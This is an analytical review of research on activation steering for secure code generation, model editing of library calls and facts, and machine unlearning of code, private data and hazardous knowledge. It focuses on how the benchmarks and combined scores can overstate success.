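The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "Vulnerable" is the share of programs in which the analyzer CodeQL found the weakness, and "Correct" is the share that GPT-4.1 judged to do the task. GPT-4.1's judgments largely agreed with a human's.

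| Weakness | Vulnerable: no steering | Safety only | DuoSteer | Correct: no steering | Safety only | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-022, path traversal | 32.9% | 27.1% | 30.0% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 61.4% |
| CWE-079, cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 17.6% | 3.9% | 90.2% | 78.4% | 82.3% |
| CWE-094, code injection | 51.0% | 33.3% | 37.2% | 25.5% | 9.8% | 27.5% |
| CWE-295, certificate checks | 5.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 41.2% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
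| CWE-502, unsafe deserialization | 64.7% | 19.6% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 54.9% | 94.1% |

DuoSteer did best on CWE-502, where it removed every detected vulnerability and raised correctness from 58.8% to 94.1%. On CWE-094, it restored the correctness lost to safety steering, but with a slightly smaller security gain. On CWE-022, it reduced correctness and barely improved security.

Yan and Yao got these results by trying many combinations of heads and strengths on the evaluation tasks themselves and picking the best. In a fairer test, they chose the settings on 100 separate pairs for each weakness. They score both versions as C(1 − V), where C is the share of correct programs and V is the share of vulnerable ones.

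| Change in C(1 − V), in points | Settings chosen on the evaluation tasks | Settings chosen on separate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-022 | −5.9 | −6.9 |
| CWE-079 | +38.4 | +35.2 |
| CWE-094 | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| CWE-295 | +17.2 | +11.0 |
| CWE-502 | +73.3 | +73.3 |

The two largest gains remained, but the gain on CWE-094 nearly disappeared. The size of the CWE-502 gain also depends on how the model picks its tokens. At temperature 0, which the table uses, DuoSteer scored 94.1 on CWE-502. With ordinary random sampling, it scored 39.6, still well above the unsteered model's 9.7.

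Three of the weaknesses come with unit tests, which Yan and Yao ran on the same programs. The share that passed rose from 62.7% to 88.2% on CWE-502 and from 43.1% to 51.0% on CWE-094, but steering lowered it from 86.3% to 78.4% on CWE-079 (cross-site scripting), even with the correctness direction.

### What the combined score leaves open

Yan and Yao call C(1 − V) a joint score, but it multiplies two averages. It equals the joint success rate only if correct and incorrect programs are equally likely to be vulnerable. That may well be false, for example in a code injection task, where the easiest way to write a working program may also make it vulnerable.

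As with hit rates and pass rates, though, the two averages limit the joint rate, J, to a range. J can't be higher than the share of correct programs or the share of safe ones. And even if every vulnerable program is also correct, at least C − V of the programs must be correct and safe. Therefore

max(0, C − V) ≤ J ≤ min(C, 1 − V)

On CWE-094 without steering, 13 of the 51 programs were correct and 26 were vulnerable. The share of programs that were both correct and safe could be as low as 0, if all 13 correct programs were vulnerable, or as high as 25.5%, if none were. The reported score of 12.5% falls within that range.

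| Weakness | C(1 − V), no steering | Possible joint rate | C(1 − V), DuoSteer | Possible joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-022 | 48.9% | 40.0–67.1% | 43.0% | 31.4–61.4% |
| CWE-079 | 40.7% | 35.3–45.1% | 79.1% | 78.4–82.3% |
| CWE-094 | 12.5% | 0–25.5% | 17.2% | 0–27.5% |
| CWE-295 | 38.8% | 35.3–41.2% | 56.0% | 53.0–60.8% |
| CWE-502 | 20.8% | 0–35.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

On three of the five weaknesses, the ranges before and after steering don't overlap, so the joint rate must have risen. It rose by at least 58.8 points on CWE-502, 33.3 on CWE-079 and 11.8 on CWE-295. On CWE-094 and CWE-022, the ranges overlap, so the joint rate could have risen or fallen. These ranges assume that the analyzer's and the judge's verdicts are correct. Yan and Yao had both verdicts for every program, so they could have counted the joint successes directly.

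### Security steering with a measured joint rate

Wendlinger and colleagues did count programs that were both correct and secure. They ran unit tests and two static analyzers on the same programs and report the joint rate as Secure-Pass@1. Their steering method is simpler than DuoSteer. They showed each model 50 multiple-choice questions, each with a secure and an insecure version of a Python program, and recorded the activations at the answer letter. They then added the difference between the average activations for secure and insecure answers at a single layer, with α = 1 and little tuning.

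The results below are for a benchmark of 91 prompts in C, C++ and Python, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Secure-Pass@1 before | Secure-Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B | 52.9% | 53.1% | 33.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama3.1 8B | 75.9% | 78.8% | 49.7% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.2% | 76.5% | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3% | 84.4% | 52.8% | 60.3% |
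| CodeLlama 7B | 68.1% | 65.7% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 73.0% | 72.9% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

The joint rate rose for all six models, and only CodeLlama lost a noticeable share of its working programs. The smallest gains may be noise, because steering Llama3.1 and CodeLlama toward insecure code also raised their joint rates by just under a point, about as much as StarCoder2 gained from steering toward security.

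CodeLlama's results also show that multiplying averages can mislead. Its SVEN security rate, which ignores whether the code works, rose from 69.2% to 72.0%. Multiplying this rate by pass@1 gives 47.1% before steering and 47.3% after, which would suggest that steering had almost no effect, but the measured joint rate rose by 6.1 points.

On a second benchmark, CWEval, which covers five programming languages, the joint rate rose by 1.1 to 3.3 points for the four models tested. Pass@1 rose by 3.9 points for Llama3.1 and fell by 0.5 to 1.6 for the other three.

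Wendlinger and colleagues also compared steering with SafeCoder, the fine-tuning method, on CodeLlama and Mistral. Steering did far better on CodeLlama, with a joint rate of 48.2% against SafeCoder's 25.5%. On Mistral, the two methods were about even, using the 48.7% reported for steering in the main results against SafeCoder's 49.0%. The comparison table gives steering 42.2% on Mistral, but that row looks like a copying error because it matches the results for CodeLlama without steering on all four measures.

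Asking for security in words worked much worse for one model, StarCoder2. Putting a comment that emphasized security at the start of its code raised its security rate from 61.3% to 81.7%, but many of the outputs consisted only of comments. Its pass@1 fell from 73.0% to 19.6%, and its joint rate from 45.5% to 13.7%.

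## Edited models: does the corrected knowledge produce working code and answers?

Steering changes how a model responds in general, while model editing aims to change a single fact or function call and leave everything else alone. Researchers usually judge an edit by four criteria, and Lin and colleagues checked the same four on outdated library calls. Effectiveness is success on the prompt used for the edit, generalization is success on a reworded version, and portability is success in different code that needs the same call. Specificity means output on unrelated prompts stays the same.

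In factual editing, portability usually means that the model can reason with the new fact. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. Many papers call effectiveness "efficacy" or "reliability", and specificity "locality".

### Why an edit can change unrelated behavior

ROME, the lookup-table method of Meng and colleagues, first finds the subject's key k and a value v* that produces the new answer. It then replaces the weight matrix W with

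W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction among the keys. Multiplying W′ by k gives v*, as intended. But for any other key q, the result is

W′q = Wq + s(v* − Wk), with s = kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k

The edit therefore also changes the output for q unless s is zero. Suppose k = (1, 0), q = (0.6, 0.8) and C weights all directions equally. Then s = 0.6, and the output for q moves by 60% of the change made for k. Using C keeps the total disturbance small, but the outputs for some other keys still change.

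Code adds another difficulty because it has no clear subject like "Space Needle". Lin and colleagues used the code before the call as the key instead, but ROME produced the new call on at most 2% of the edited prompts. It also changed more than half of the calls in unrelated code.

GRACE leaves the weights unchanged and stores each edit's key with a replacement activation, which it uses only when a new input's key is close enough to the stored one. Qwen2.5-Coder edited with GRACE produced the new call on 97.8% of the edited prompts and preserved 99.2% of unrelated calls. But it produced the new call on only 6.3% of the reworded prompts, whose keys were usually too far from the stored ones.

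### The right call in the wrong program

Lin and colleagues compared ten editing methods on three small coding models. The most effective was AdaLoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of the full weights. Their own version, AdaLoRA-L, avoids the layers that matter for library calls in general. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder:

| Method | Edited prompts: new call | Edited prompts: whole line matches | Different code: new call | Different code: whole line matches | Unrelated code: call preserved |
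|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 55.5% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 99.2% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 60.4% | 71.4% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 63.9% | 74.3% | 21.4% | 88.1% |

In different code, AdaLoRA-L wrote the new call 74.3% of the time but matched the whole reference line only 21.4% of the time. Neither figure measures how many completions work, because the first includes calls with the wrong arguments and the second excludes lines that differ harmlessly from the reference.

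The following program is invented, but the difference between the two library functions is real. The program should reduce a set of points to the k directions in which they vary most.

```python
def project(points, k):
    centered = points - points.mean(dim=0)
    U, S, V = torch.linalg.svd(centered)
    return centered @ V[:, :k]
```

The old function, `torch.svd`, returned those directions as the columns of its third output. The new one returns them as rows, but the program still takes columns. Suppose the points are three-dimensional and vary most along the second axis, less along the third and least along the first. With k = 1, the program should keep the second coordinate, but it keeps the third. The program doesn't crash and contains the new call, so it would count as a successful edit. Even a whole-line comparison could miss the mistake, which is on the next line. One unit test with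 these points would catch it.

Lin and colleagues ran code to measure the side effects of editing. AdaLoRA lowered pass@1 on HumanEval by 3.7 to 10.3 percentage points on the three models, while AdaLoRA-L changed it by only 0.6 points. The test used separate prompts from the edits, so it doesn't show whether programs with the new calls worked.

### Requiring the program to work

Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) had already used a stricter test in *CodeUpdateArena*. They used GPT-4 to invent 161 updates to 54 Python functions, such as a `reverse` option for NumPy's `argsort`, and to write 670 problems that call for them. Because the updates were invented, no model had seen them in training.

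A solution counted as correct only if it passed every test with the updated function installed and failed at least one with the old function. The second condition rules out programs that call `argsort` but ignore the new option. This measure is called UPass@k. The edited models were also tested on 82 HumanEval problems to measure side effects.

The table gives first-attempt results for one of their three open models, DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5.

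| How the model got the update | Passes using the update (UPass@1) | Passes with or without using it | HumanEval sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.2% | 46.8% | 67.1% |
| Documentation in the prompt | 11.8% | 50.9% | – |
| Training on the documentation | 3.6% | 47.0% | 56.4% |
| Training on worked examples | 29.4% | 38.7% | 37.3% |

Training on documentation barely helped the model use the update. Training on worked examples helped much more, but the model then solved fewer of the benchmark's problems and its HumanEval score fell by almost half. The same training also cut CodeLlama's HumanEval score from 39.8% to 17.0%, but the older DeepSeek-Coder-v1 improved on all three measures.

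A newer method reduces the damage, but most programs the edited model writes still fail. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen-3-4B to favor the new behavior over the old, in a way meant to survive later weight changes. UPass@1 reached 20.4%, compared with 17.7% for ordinary LoRA training and 15.4% for putting the update in the prompt. HumanEval fell only from 62.8% to 59.2%. *ReCode* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to make models better at applying updates given in the prompt.

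### Workarounds and misused functions

Chhetri and colleagues counted workarounds separately and found that many passing programs avoided the altered function. After a GRACE edit, CodeLlama solved 41% of the problems within five attempts, using the new function correctly on 13% and working around it on the other 28%. A workaround is fine for a user who only wants a working program, but it doesn't show that the edit succeeded.

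They therefore wrote ten problems that can't be solved without the function in question. Before editing, the three models solved four, seven and eight of them with the original functions. After editing with any of the seven methods, no model solved more than two.

A single edit could also break unrelated code. Relative to a score of 100% before editing, DeepSeek-Coder scored 36% on problems involving unaltered functions after a ROME edit, and 83% after a GRACE edit. Some of the GRACE loss may be chance, since the models sampled their answers, but chance can't easily explain ROME's much larger loss.

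A model may misuse a function even when given the right documentation. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, gave 11 models the documentation for 270 real library changes and ran the resulting programs with the matching library version. According to an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini at least partly adopted the change in 265 cases, but only 195 of those programs ran. CodeLlama-13B adopted 119 of 128 changes to existing functions, but only 17 of those programs ran. When the researchers told it to reason first and then check its own code, 77 of 120 programs ran.

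These models were all trained on data collected before 2024, so newer ones may do better. The experiment also had no unit tests, so it could miss programs that ran but gave the wrong result, as in the projection example.

### How factual edits get inflated scores

In Yang and colleagues' study, success fell from about 96% under the usual test to 39% in realistic use, partly because the usual test uses teacher forcing. The tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer, so one mistake can't lead to another. Suppose a model predicts 90% of tokens correctly when given the correct earlier ones, and its errors are independent. It would score 90% under teacher forcing but write only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of five-token answers correctly on its own.

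Yang and colleagues varied the test settings for Llama-3-8B on 3,000 questions to separate the causes. They changed one more part of the test in each row below. FT-M fine-tunes part of the model, and WISE keeps edits in a separate memory.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, output cut to the answer's length, credit for each matching token | 100% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
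| Model continues from its own tokens | 100% | 96.7% | 99.6% | 76.5% |
| LLM judge grades the whole answer | 100% | 95.4% | 99.2% | 70.0% |
| Model decides when to stop | 20.2% | 47.8% | 30.1% | 4.6% |
| Prompt also contains instructions | 52.8% | 55.6% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

The largest drop came from letting the models generate text until they stopped on their own. One correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others kept repeating the right answer. A developer could stop the repetition with a better prompt or stopping rule, which may be why instructions helped FT-M so much. Removing false additions is harder, because the developer would need to know where the correct answer ends.

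Teacher forcing had a larger effect once the prompt contained instructions. With the output still cut to length, GRACE scored 41.2% under teacher forcing but 3.6% when it continued from its own tokens. The instructions probably changed the key enough that GRACE no longer retrieved the stored edit.

### Damage from many edits

Real models would need many corrections, and each weight change can disturb earlier corrections. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) defines specificity by comparing the model with its state just before the latest edit. By that definition, each of a thousand edits could be acceptable even if together they move the model far from its original state.

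Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 successive edits, models edited with FT-M still answered 23% to 53% of the edited questions correctly in realistic use, depending on the model. No other method exceeded 20%. But FT-M preserved at most 20% of answers to unrelated questions. GRACE preserved all of them, but models edited with it answered only about 2% of the edited questions correctly.

The damage to code was even more severe. In Chhetri and colleagues' experiments, successive edits with ROME, MEMIT, PMET or MALMEN left all three models unable to solve any of the test problems, including those with unaltered functions. One model wrote "defdefdef" over and over. Some of this output still passed the compilation check because Python can read an unbroken run of those letters as a valid variable name.

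Newer methods hold up much better. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, introduced GLIME, which records the directions used by earlier edits in a matrix B. If G is the weight change that training calls for, GLIME applies

G̃ = G(I − BBᵀ)

If a key q lies entirely within the recorded directions, then G̃q = 0, so the new edit doesn't change what q retrieves. GLIME also retrains on some earlier edits and on pairs of better and worse answers to ordinary prompts.

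Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were each edited one fact at a time and tested after the last edit. The table compares GLIME with AlphaEdit, an earlier method that also restricts the direction of weight changes.

| Model and method | Edited prompts, teacher forcing | Edited prompts, own tokens | Reworded prompts, own tokens | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AlphaEdit | 91.2% | 60.4% | 51.4% | 7.9% |
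| Llama, GLIME | 93.7% | 83.0% | 80.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen, AlphaEdit | 98.6% | 20.1% | 38.9% | 8.1% |
| Qwen, GLIME | 95.8% | 77.2% | 81.2% | 16.8% |

On Qwen, AlphaEdit looked better than GLIME under teacher forcing but did far worse when the model wrote its own answers. GLIME's edits mostly survived, but the model could rarely use them in multi-step reasoning. In a longer test, AlphaEdit's performance fell sharply after about 3,000 edits, while GLIME's stayed much more stable up to 5,000.

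Other recent methods also aim to limit the damage from editing. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports preserving general abilities better than earlier methods over thousands of edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports that its method stays stable up to 10,000 edits and better preserves abilities including mathematics and coding.

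Here too, how much damage editing appears to do depends on the ability test. In Jung and colleagues' study, Llama edited with WISE scored 77.8% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, down from 80.2%. But its score fell from 50.3% to 12.9% on SQuADv2, where it has to write answers about a passage, and from 53.2% to 20.9% on a test of following checkable instructions.

### The case for narrow scoring

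If a small model writes a failing program after an edit, the edit may have failed, or the task may always have been too hard for the model. Checking only for the new call can show whether the edit worked. Lin and colleagues also point out that testing whole programs would require separate tests for more than 3,000 cases, and that their prompts often lack the context needed to write the rest of the program.

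They also prefer a narrow test for side effects. HumanEval measures general coding ability, so it may miss an edit that disrupts calls to a few other library functions. Checking those calls directly is more precise, though it still doesn't show whether the surrounding programs run.

When an update only renames a function, the model may mostly need to learn to write the new call. The narrow score is less informative when the update also changes the arguments or return values, as in the projection example.

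Success on the edited prompts is also a poor guide to damage elsewhere. In Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues' experiments on facts, all the methods succeeded on 97% to 98% of the edited prompts, but MEMIT lowered Qwen-3-4B's MMLU accuracy from 71.7% to as low as 55.1%. Their own method kept it within about a point of the original. Old facts also returned after later edits in 11% to 17% of cases with ordinary LoRA and 4% to 8% with their method.

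An edited model can recall the edited facts but fail to answer questions about them. When Jung and colleagues removed the training on better and worse answers from GLIME, Llama recalled 82.6% of the edited facts, compared with 83.0% under the full method. But its accuracy on four-option questions about those facts fell from 63.3% to 1.4%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers to questions in that format.

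## Unlearned models: what is lost along with the forgotten material

Model editing replaces an old answer with a new one. Unlearning often has no replacement answer, so it makes the unwanted output less likely and leaves the model to produce something else. Researchers use a forget set of material the model should lose and a retain set of material it should keep. They use both sets to train the model and then to test it, often with different questions.

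### Losses that push probabilities down

Gradient ascent trains the model to minimize

log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the unwanted output y after the prompt x. This quantity has no lowest value. It is about −0.7 at a probability of 0.5 and −6.9 at 0.001, and it keeps falling, so the model can never forget enough to satisfy the objective.

The push also gets stronger as the model forgets. Its effect on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.1 when the token has a probability of 0.9, and rises to 0.99 once its probability has fallen to 0.01. Every push changes weights that the model also needs for other work.

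SimNPO, a loss adapted from methods that train models on human preferences, weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. Let L be the model's average loss per token on the unwanted output, −log π(y | x) / |y|, where |y| is the number of tokens. With its margin parameter set to zero, SimNPO minimizes

(2/β) log(1 + e^(−βL))

which can't fall below zero. With β = 2.5, its push is as strong as that of gradient ascent on L when L is 0, but only 15% as strong at L = 1 and 1.3% at L = 2. SimNPO's predecessor, NPO, works similarly but measures forgetting relative to the original model's probabilities.

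### Equal forgetting, unequal damage

In *When Forgetting Builds Reliability*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared both losses with their own method on models that write Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. They trained four models on 1,000 designs until the models had largely memorized them, then made the models forget 100, 200 or 300 of those designs. They measured the remaining ability by pass@1 on held-out tasks, where a circuit had to compile and pass a simulation.

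The main measure of forgetting was MinK++, which is based on the tokens in a design that are least likely under the model, adjusted for how predictable each position is. A model that has memorized the design gives even those tokens a fairly high probability, while a model that was never trained on it typically scores about 0.5. CodeLlama-7B started with a MinK++ of 0.80 and a pass@1 of 49%.

| Designs to forget | Gradient ascent: MinK++ | Pass@1 | SimNPO: MinK++ | Pass@1 | New method: MinK++ | Pass@1 |
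|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 | 40% | 0.51 | 40% | 0.53 | 47% |
| 200 | 0.53 | 26% | 0.53 | 20% | 0.54 | 45% |
| 300 | 0.54 | 3% | 0.53 | 1% | 0.53 | 44% |

The MinK++ scores match because the researchers kept training each model until its score settled near 0.5. The models' pass@1 scores can therefore be compared fairly, much as Heyman and Vandeputte compared trait scores at equal coherence. A model that had lost nearly all its ability would get about the same MinK++ score as one that had kept most of it.

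SimNPO did as badly as gradient ascent, so weakening the training signal against the forgotten designs didn't prevent the damage. Verilog designs all use the same few reserved words, such as `module`, `assign` and `always`. Training a model to avoid 300 whole designs also trains it to avoid those words, which it needs to write any circuit.

The new method changes SimNPO by leaving reserved words and other marked syntax out of the loss, and by stopping training on a design once its penalty falls below a floor of 0.35. With the study's settings, the penalty reaches that floor when the loss on the design is about 0.24. CodeLlama's loss on unseen code was 0.30 before unlearning, so training stops roughly when the forgotten design has become as unfamiliar as new code. Gradient ascent raised the loss on unseen code from 0.30 to 1.00. The study doesn't test the two changes separately, so we can't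 tell which one matters more.

Even with the new method, Llama-3-8B fell from 53% to 24% after forgetting 300 designs, though gradient ascent and SimNPO left it lower, at 15% and 10%. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder lost only 2 points each with the new method.

A second forgetting measure, PrivLeak, is harder to interpret. For CodeLlama it fell from 0.98 to only about 0.72 under all three methods. Liang, Li and colleagues describe PrivLeak as the probability that the model reproduces forgotten code. But a model that solves 1% of its tasks is unlikely to reproduce whole designs 72% of the time, so the score probably isn't a literal probability. The score may still mean that traces of the designs remain.

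### Forgetting files, function calls and passwords

*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports similar damage in ordinary programming. The researchers made CodeLlama-7B forget 100 code files that stood in for copyrighted work. Existing methods reached a forgetting score of about 90%, but the models' ability to write code that passed HumanEval's tests fell by more than 60%. Some models refused to write code or produced only line breaks.

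Such failures raise the forgetting score, which is one minus the textual similarity between the model's continuation of a file and the file's real second half. A page of line breaks would therefore score almost perfectly.

PROD, the study's own method, gives the model something to produce in place of the forgotten token. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.6 and three alternatives 0.28, 0.08 and 0.04, PROD removes the token and rescales the alternatives to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It then drops the least likely alternatives, in this case the last one, rescales the other two to 0.78 and 0.22, and trains the model toward those probabilities. These targets come from the original model and stay fixed, so training has an end point. PROD gave the best balance of forgetting and working code on all three of the study's tasks, which also covered insecure code and outdated function calls.

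Forgetting whole files damaged models the most, and the losses were smaller when the material was shorter. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) covers only outdated function calls. In its tests, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B kept 95.2% of its HumanEval performance after unlearning with PROD and 94.5% with SimNPO. With versions of these methods that also trained the model to use the replacement calls, it kept 101.1% and 97.1%, respectively. These percentages are averages of the results for pass@1, pass@3 and pass@5.

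Training a model to forget an outdated API call can also make it forget the current one. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), gradient ascent cut Qwen2.5-Coder's exact matches with outdated PyTorch calls from 34.1% to 2.0%, but matches with current calls also fell, from 11.1% to 1.6%. Combining gradient ascent with ordinary training on material the model should keep instead cut outdated matches to 5.5% and raised current matches to 24.7%. Like the narrow scores for edited models, exact matches don't show whether the programs run.

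A model can unlearn passwords and email addresses without unlearning most of the surrounding code. Chu, Wan and colleagues (2026) introduced CodeEraser in *Scrub It Out!*, a method that applies gradient ascent only to the secret. In a line such as `{'email': 'daniel@gmail.com', 'password': 'ABC'}`, it lowers the probability of the address and the password and continues ordinary training on the rest. Another loss term keeps the model's predictions on retained samples close to those of the original model.

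The table shows HumanEval results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after it unlearned 32 samples at once. The constraint-based method has a similar term for retained samples, but it lowers the probability of all the text in each sample to be forgotten.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 | Reported retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 61.07% | 73.61% | 77.23% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 40.67% | 53.81% | 57.63% | 71.44% |
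| Constraint-based | 48.54% | 64.70% | 69.59% | 85.83% |
| CodeEraser | 61.65% | 73.41% | 76.69% | 99.99% |

The 99.99% is an average of three ratios, each dividing a score after unlearning by the same score before it. The ratio was 100.9% for pass@1, and 99.7% and 99.3% for the other two scores. The average isn't a true retention rate, which can't exceed 100%, because repaired programs can offset broken ones. It was 102.1% for the smallest model in the study and 89.0% for CodeParrot, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

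After unlearning with CodeEraser, Qwen2.5-Coder correctly predicted 8.5% of the tokens it was meant to forget, down from 96.3%. The researchers required only a fall below 41.0%, the model's score on ordinary code it had never seen. That threshold is lenient for secrets, because ordinary code is much easier to guess than a password.

### Fewer private details, in working code

*Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning* (Gu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning on private details about 500 invented people. GPT-4 turned questions about these people into unfinished Python functions, such as one that should print a person's phone number. Five experts checked the completions for private details. A leak was direct if the completion gave the detail the prompt asked for, and indirect if it gave a different private detail.

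In their discussion, the researchers report that unlearning cut direct leaks by up to 72% and kept over 95% of functional accuracy. Their abstract reports an average cut of more than 50% and retention of about 91%. They measured functional accuracy as pass@1 on 500 separate programming tasks, and seem to have calculated retention by dividing the score after unlearning by the score before. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set kept at least 95.0% of functional accuracy on every model. The lowest retention for any method was 91.4%, so the abstract's 91% looks like a worst case.

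The study's tables imply that direct leaks fell by more than 72%. For CodeLlama-34B, the combined method cut the overall leak rate from 32.7% to 5.0% and lowered pass@1 only from 75.8% to 74.6%. Direct leaks made up 53% of all leaks before unlearning and 34% afterward, so they fell from about 17.3% of prompts to about 1.7%, a 90% drop.

Unlearning reduced indirect leaks, though less thoroughly than direct ones. Gu and colleagues' tables imply that indirect leaks fell for every model and method in the study. For CodeLlama-34B, they fell from about 15.4% of prompts to 3.3%, but their share of all leaks rose from 47% to 66% because direct leaks fell further. Gu and colleagues warn that leakage shifts from direct to indirect, but the tables don't show that unlearning created more indirect leaks.

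### How general benchmarks measure what is left

Most unlearning research is about prose and facts, and three benchmarks are especially common. The table summarizes them, based on the descriptions in Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, and in *Leak@k* (2025).

| Benchmark | Material to forget | How researchers test what remains |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about 1%, 5% or 10% of 200 invented authors | Questions about the other authors, real authors and the world |
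| MUSE-News | BBC news articles | 100 questions about articles the model should keep, with keyword answers |
| WMDP | Expert knowledge useful for making weapons or attacking computers | MMLU, including biology and computer security |

TOFU scores include word overlap with the right answer, the probability the model gives to that answer, and whether that probability is higher than the probability it gives to wrong answers. None of these scores measures performance on longer tasks such as writing a program.

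Thaker and colleagues reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested forgetting and retention with separate questions. They argue that this rewards methods that only recognize questions about the forgotten material. To demonstrate, they built a filter that returns a refusal whenever a question or answer in the TOFU benchmark contains the name of an author to be forgotten. Without any unlearning, the filter scored at least 99.7% on forgetting and 100% on retention.

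Another test combined two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about a forgotten author born in Astana and one about a retained author born in Accra. A model that had never seen the forgotten data invented an answer to the first and got the second right. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused both. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect such questions, failed to detect this one and answered both. Gradient ascent was much more stable, although its score on retained questions started lower.

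Another method, RMU, redirects a model's internal representations of the forgotten material, and a change to multiple-choice questions was just as damaging to it. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the WMDP material. The RMU model's accuracy fell to near chance, even though the right answer was still there and the original model generally did slightly better on the changed questions than on the unchanged ones.

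### How much of the failure comes from mixing questions

*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) extends the same group's tests. It measures how much of the original model's answer to a retained question survives unlearning. On WMDP, gradient ascent scored 0.23 when the question was asked alone and 0.06 when it was paired with a question about forgotten material. The paper doesn't report the original model's score on the pairs, so some of the drop may come from having to answer two questions at once.

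*SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) included the missing comparison by pairing questions that were both about retained material. For methods that only lower probabilities, adding a question about forgotten material hurt the retained answer more than adding another retained question did. Models trained to say "I don't know" often failed to answer the second question even when both were about retained material, so part of their failure was unrelated to forgetting.

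Jeung, Yoon and No score the mixed prompts with

SEPS = max(R − F, 0)

where R measures how well the model answers the retained question and F how much it reveals in answer to the other one. A score of 1 means perfect separation. One method scored 0.72 for retention and 0.97 for forgetting on separate questions, but its SEPS was only 0.04. Training on mixed prompts improved separation considerably, even with up to eight questions in a prompt.

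Some weaknesses are limited to particular methods. When Hu and colleagues inserted forgotten terms into wrong answers, RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, but the accuracy of the five other methods held up. WMDP's developers had warned against relying on their benchmark alone, so some of the criticism applies more to how researchers use it than to the benchmark itself. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* accepts the main objection and notes that clearly separated sets make unlearning look better than it is.

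The toolkits *OpenUnlearning* and its multimodal successor *Open-MMUnlearning* test whether forgetting scores can distinguish a model that knows the material from one that never learned it. They also retrain unlearned models on the forgotten material. If an unlearned model learns it much faster than a model new to it, the original score probably overstated the forgetting.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the damage to the training data. Its test suite, SUITE, measures retention at different distances from the forgotten topic. When Llama-3.2-3B unlearned the 1986 Challenger disaster using a method called PDU, its general-knowledge score went from 86% to 87%. But its accuracy on questions phrased like the forgotten ones, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 meters, fell from 36% to 20%. On other facts about the shuttle, such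 as the year of its first flight, accuracy fell from 44% to 12%.

When the researchers trained the models on SUITE's own examples of what to keep, most methods improved. With gradient ascent plus a retain set, average accuracy on material to keep rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, close to the original model's 51.1%. At least for this model and topic, most of the unintended loss came from a retain set that didn't mark the topic's boundary closely enough.

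### Intended and collateral loss

A model trained to unlearn how to make a biological weapon should fail some biology questions. In the WMDP results that Thaker and colleagues reproduce, RMU cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, and accuracy on its computer security questions fell from 65% to 45%.

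WMDP counts both subjects as knowledge to keep, so by its standard these losses are unintended damage. A developer worried about engineered viruses might still accept the loss in virology. Hu and colleagues give a harder example, a question about whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The question concerns ordinary medicine, but Botox's active ingredient is a toxin that could be used as a weapon. Researchers who classify such questions only after seeing the results can call almost any loss intended.

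*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) includes an unlearned model that repeated "Ant" and brackets when asked to describe how a virus enters a host cell. This is a clear failure, because the question is about textbook biology, and even a model that should refuse it should do so coherently.

In the privacy study, intended and collateral loss can appear in the same piece of code. One prompt set a credit card variable to an empty string, and the unlearned model completed the function with `return credit_card_account`. The function runs and returns nothing private, which is the intended loss. For a prompt about bank details, a model wrote sentences such as "Your name is Si Zhang" where Python code belonged, and left the account number blank. Gu and colleagues count both outputs as privacy protection, but only the first is a working function.

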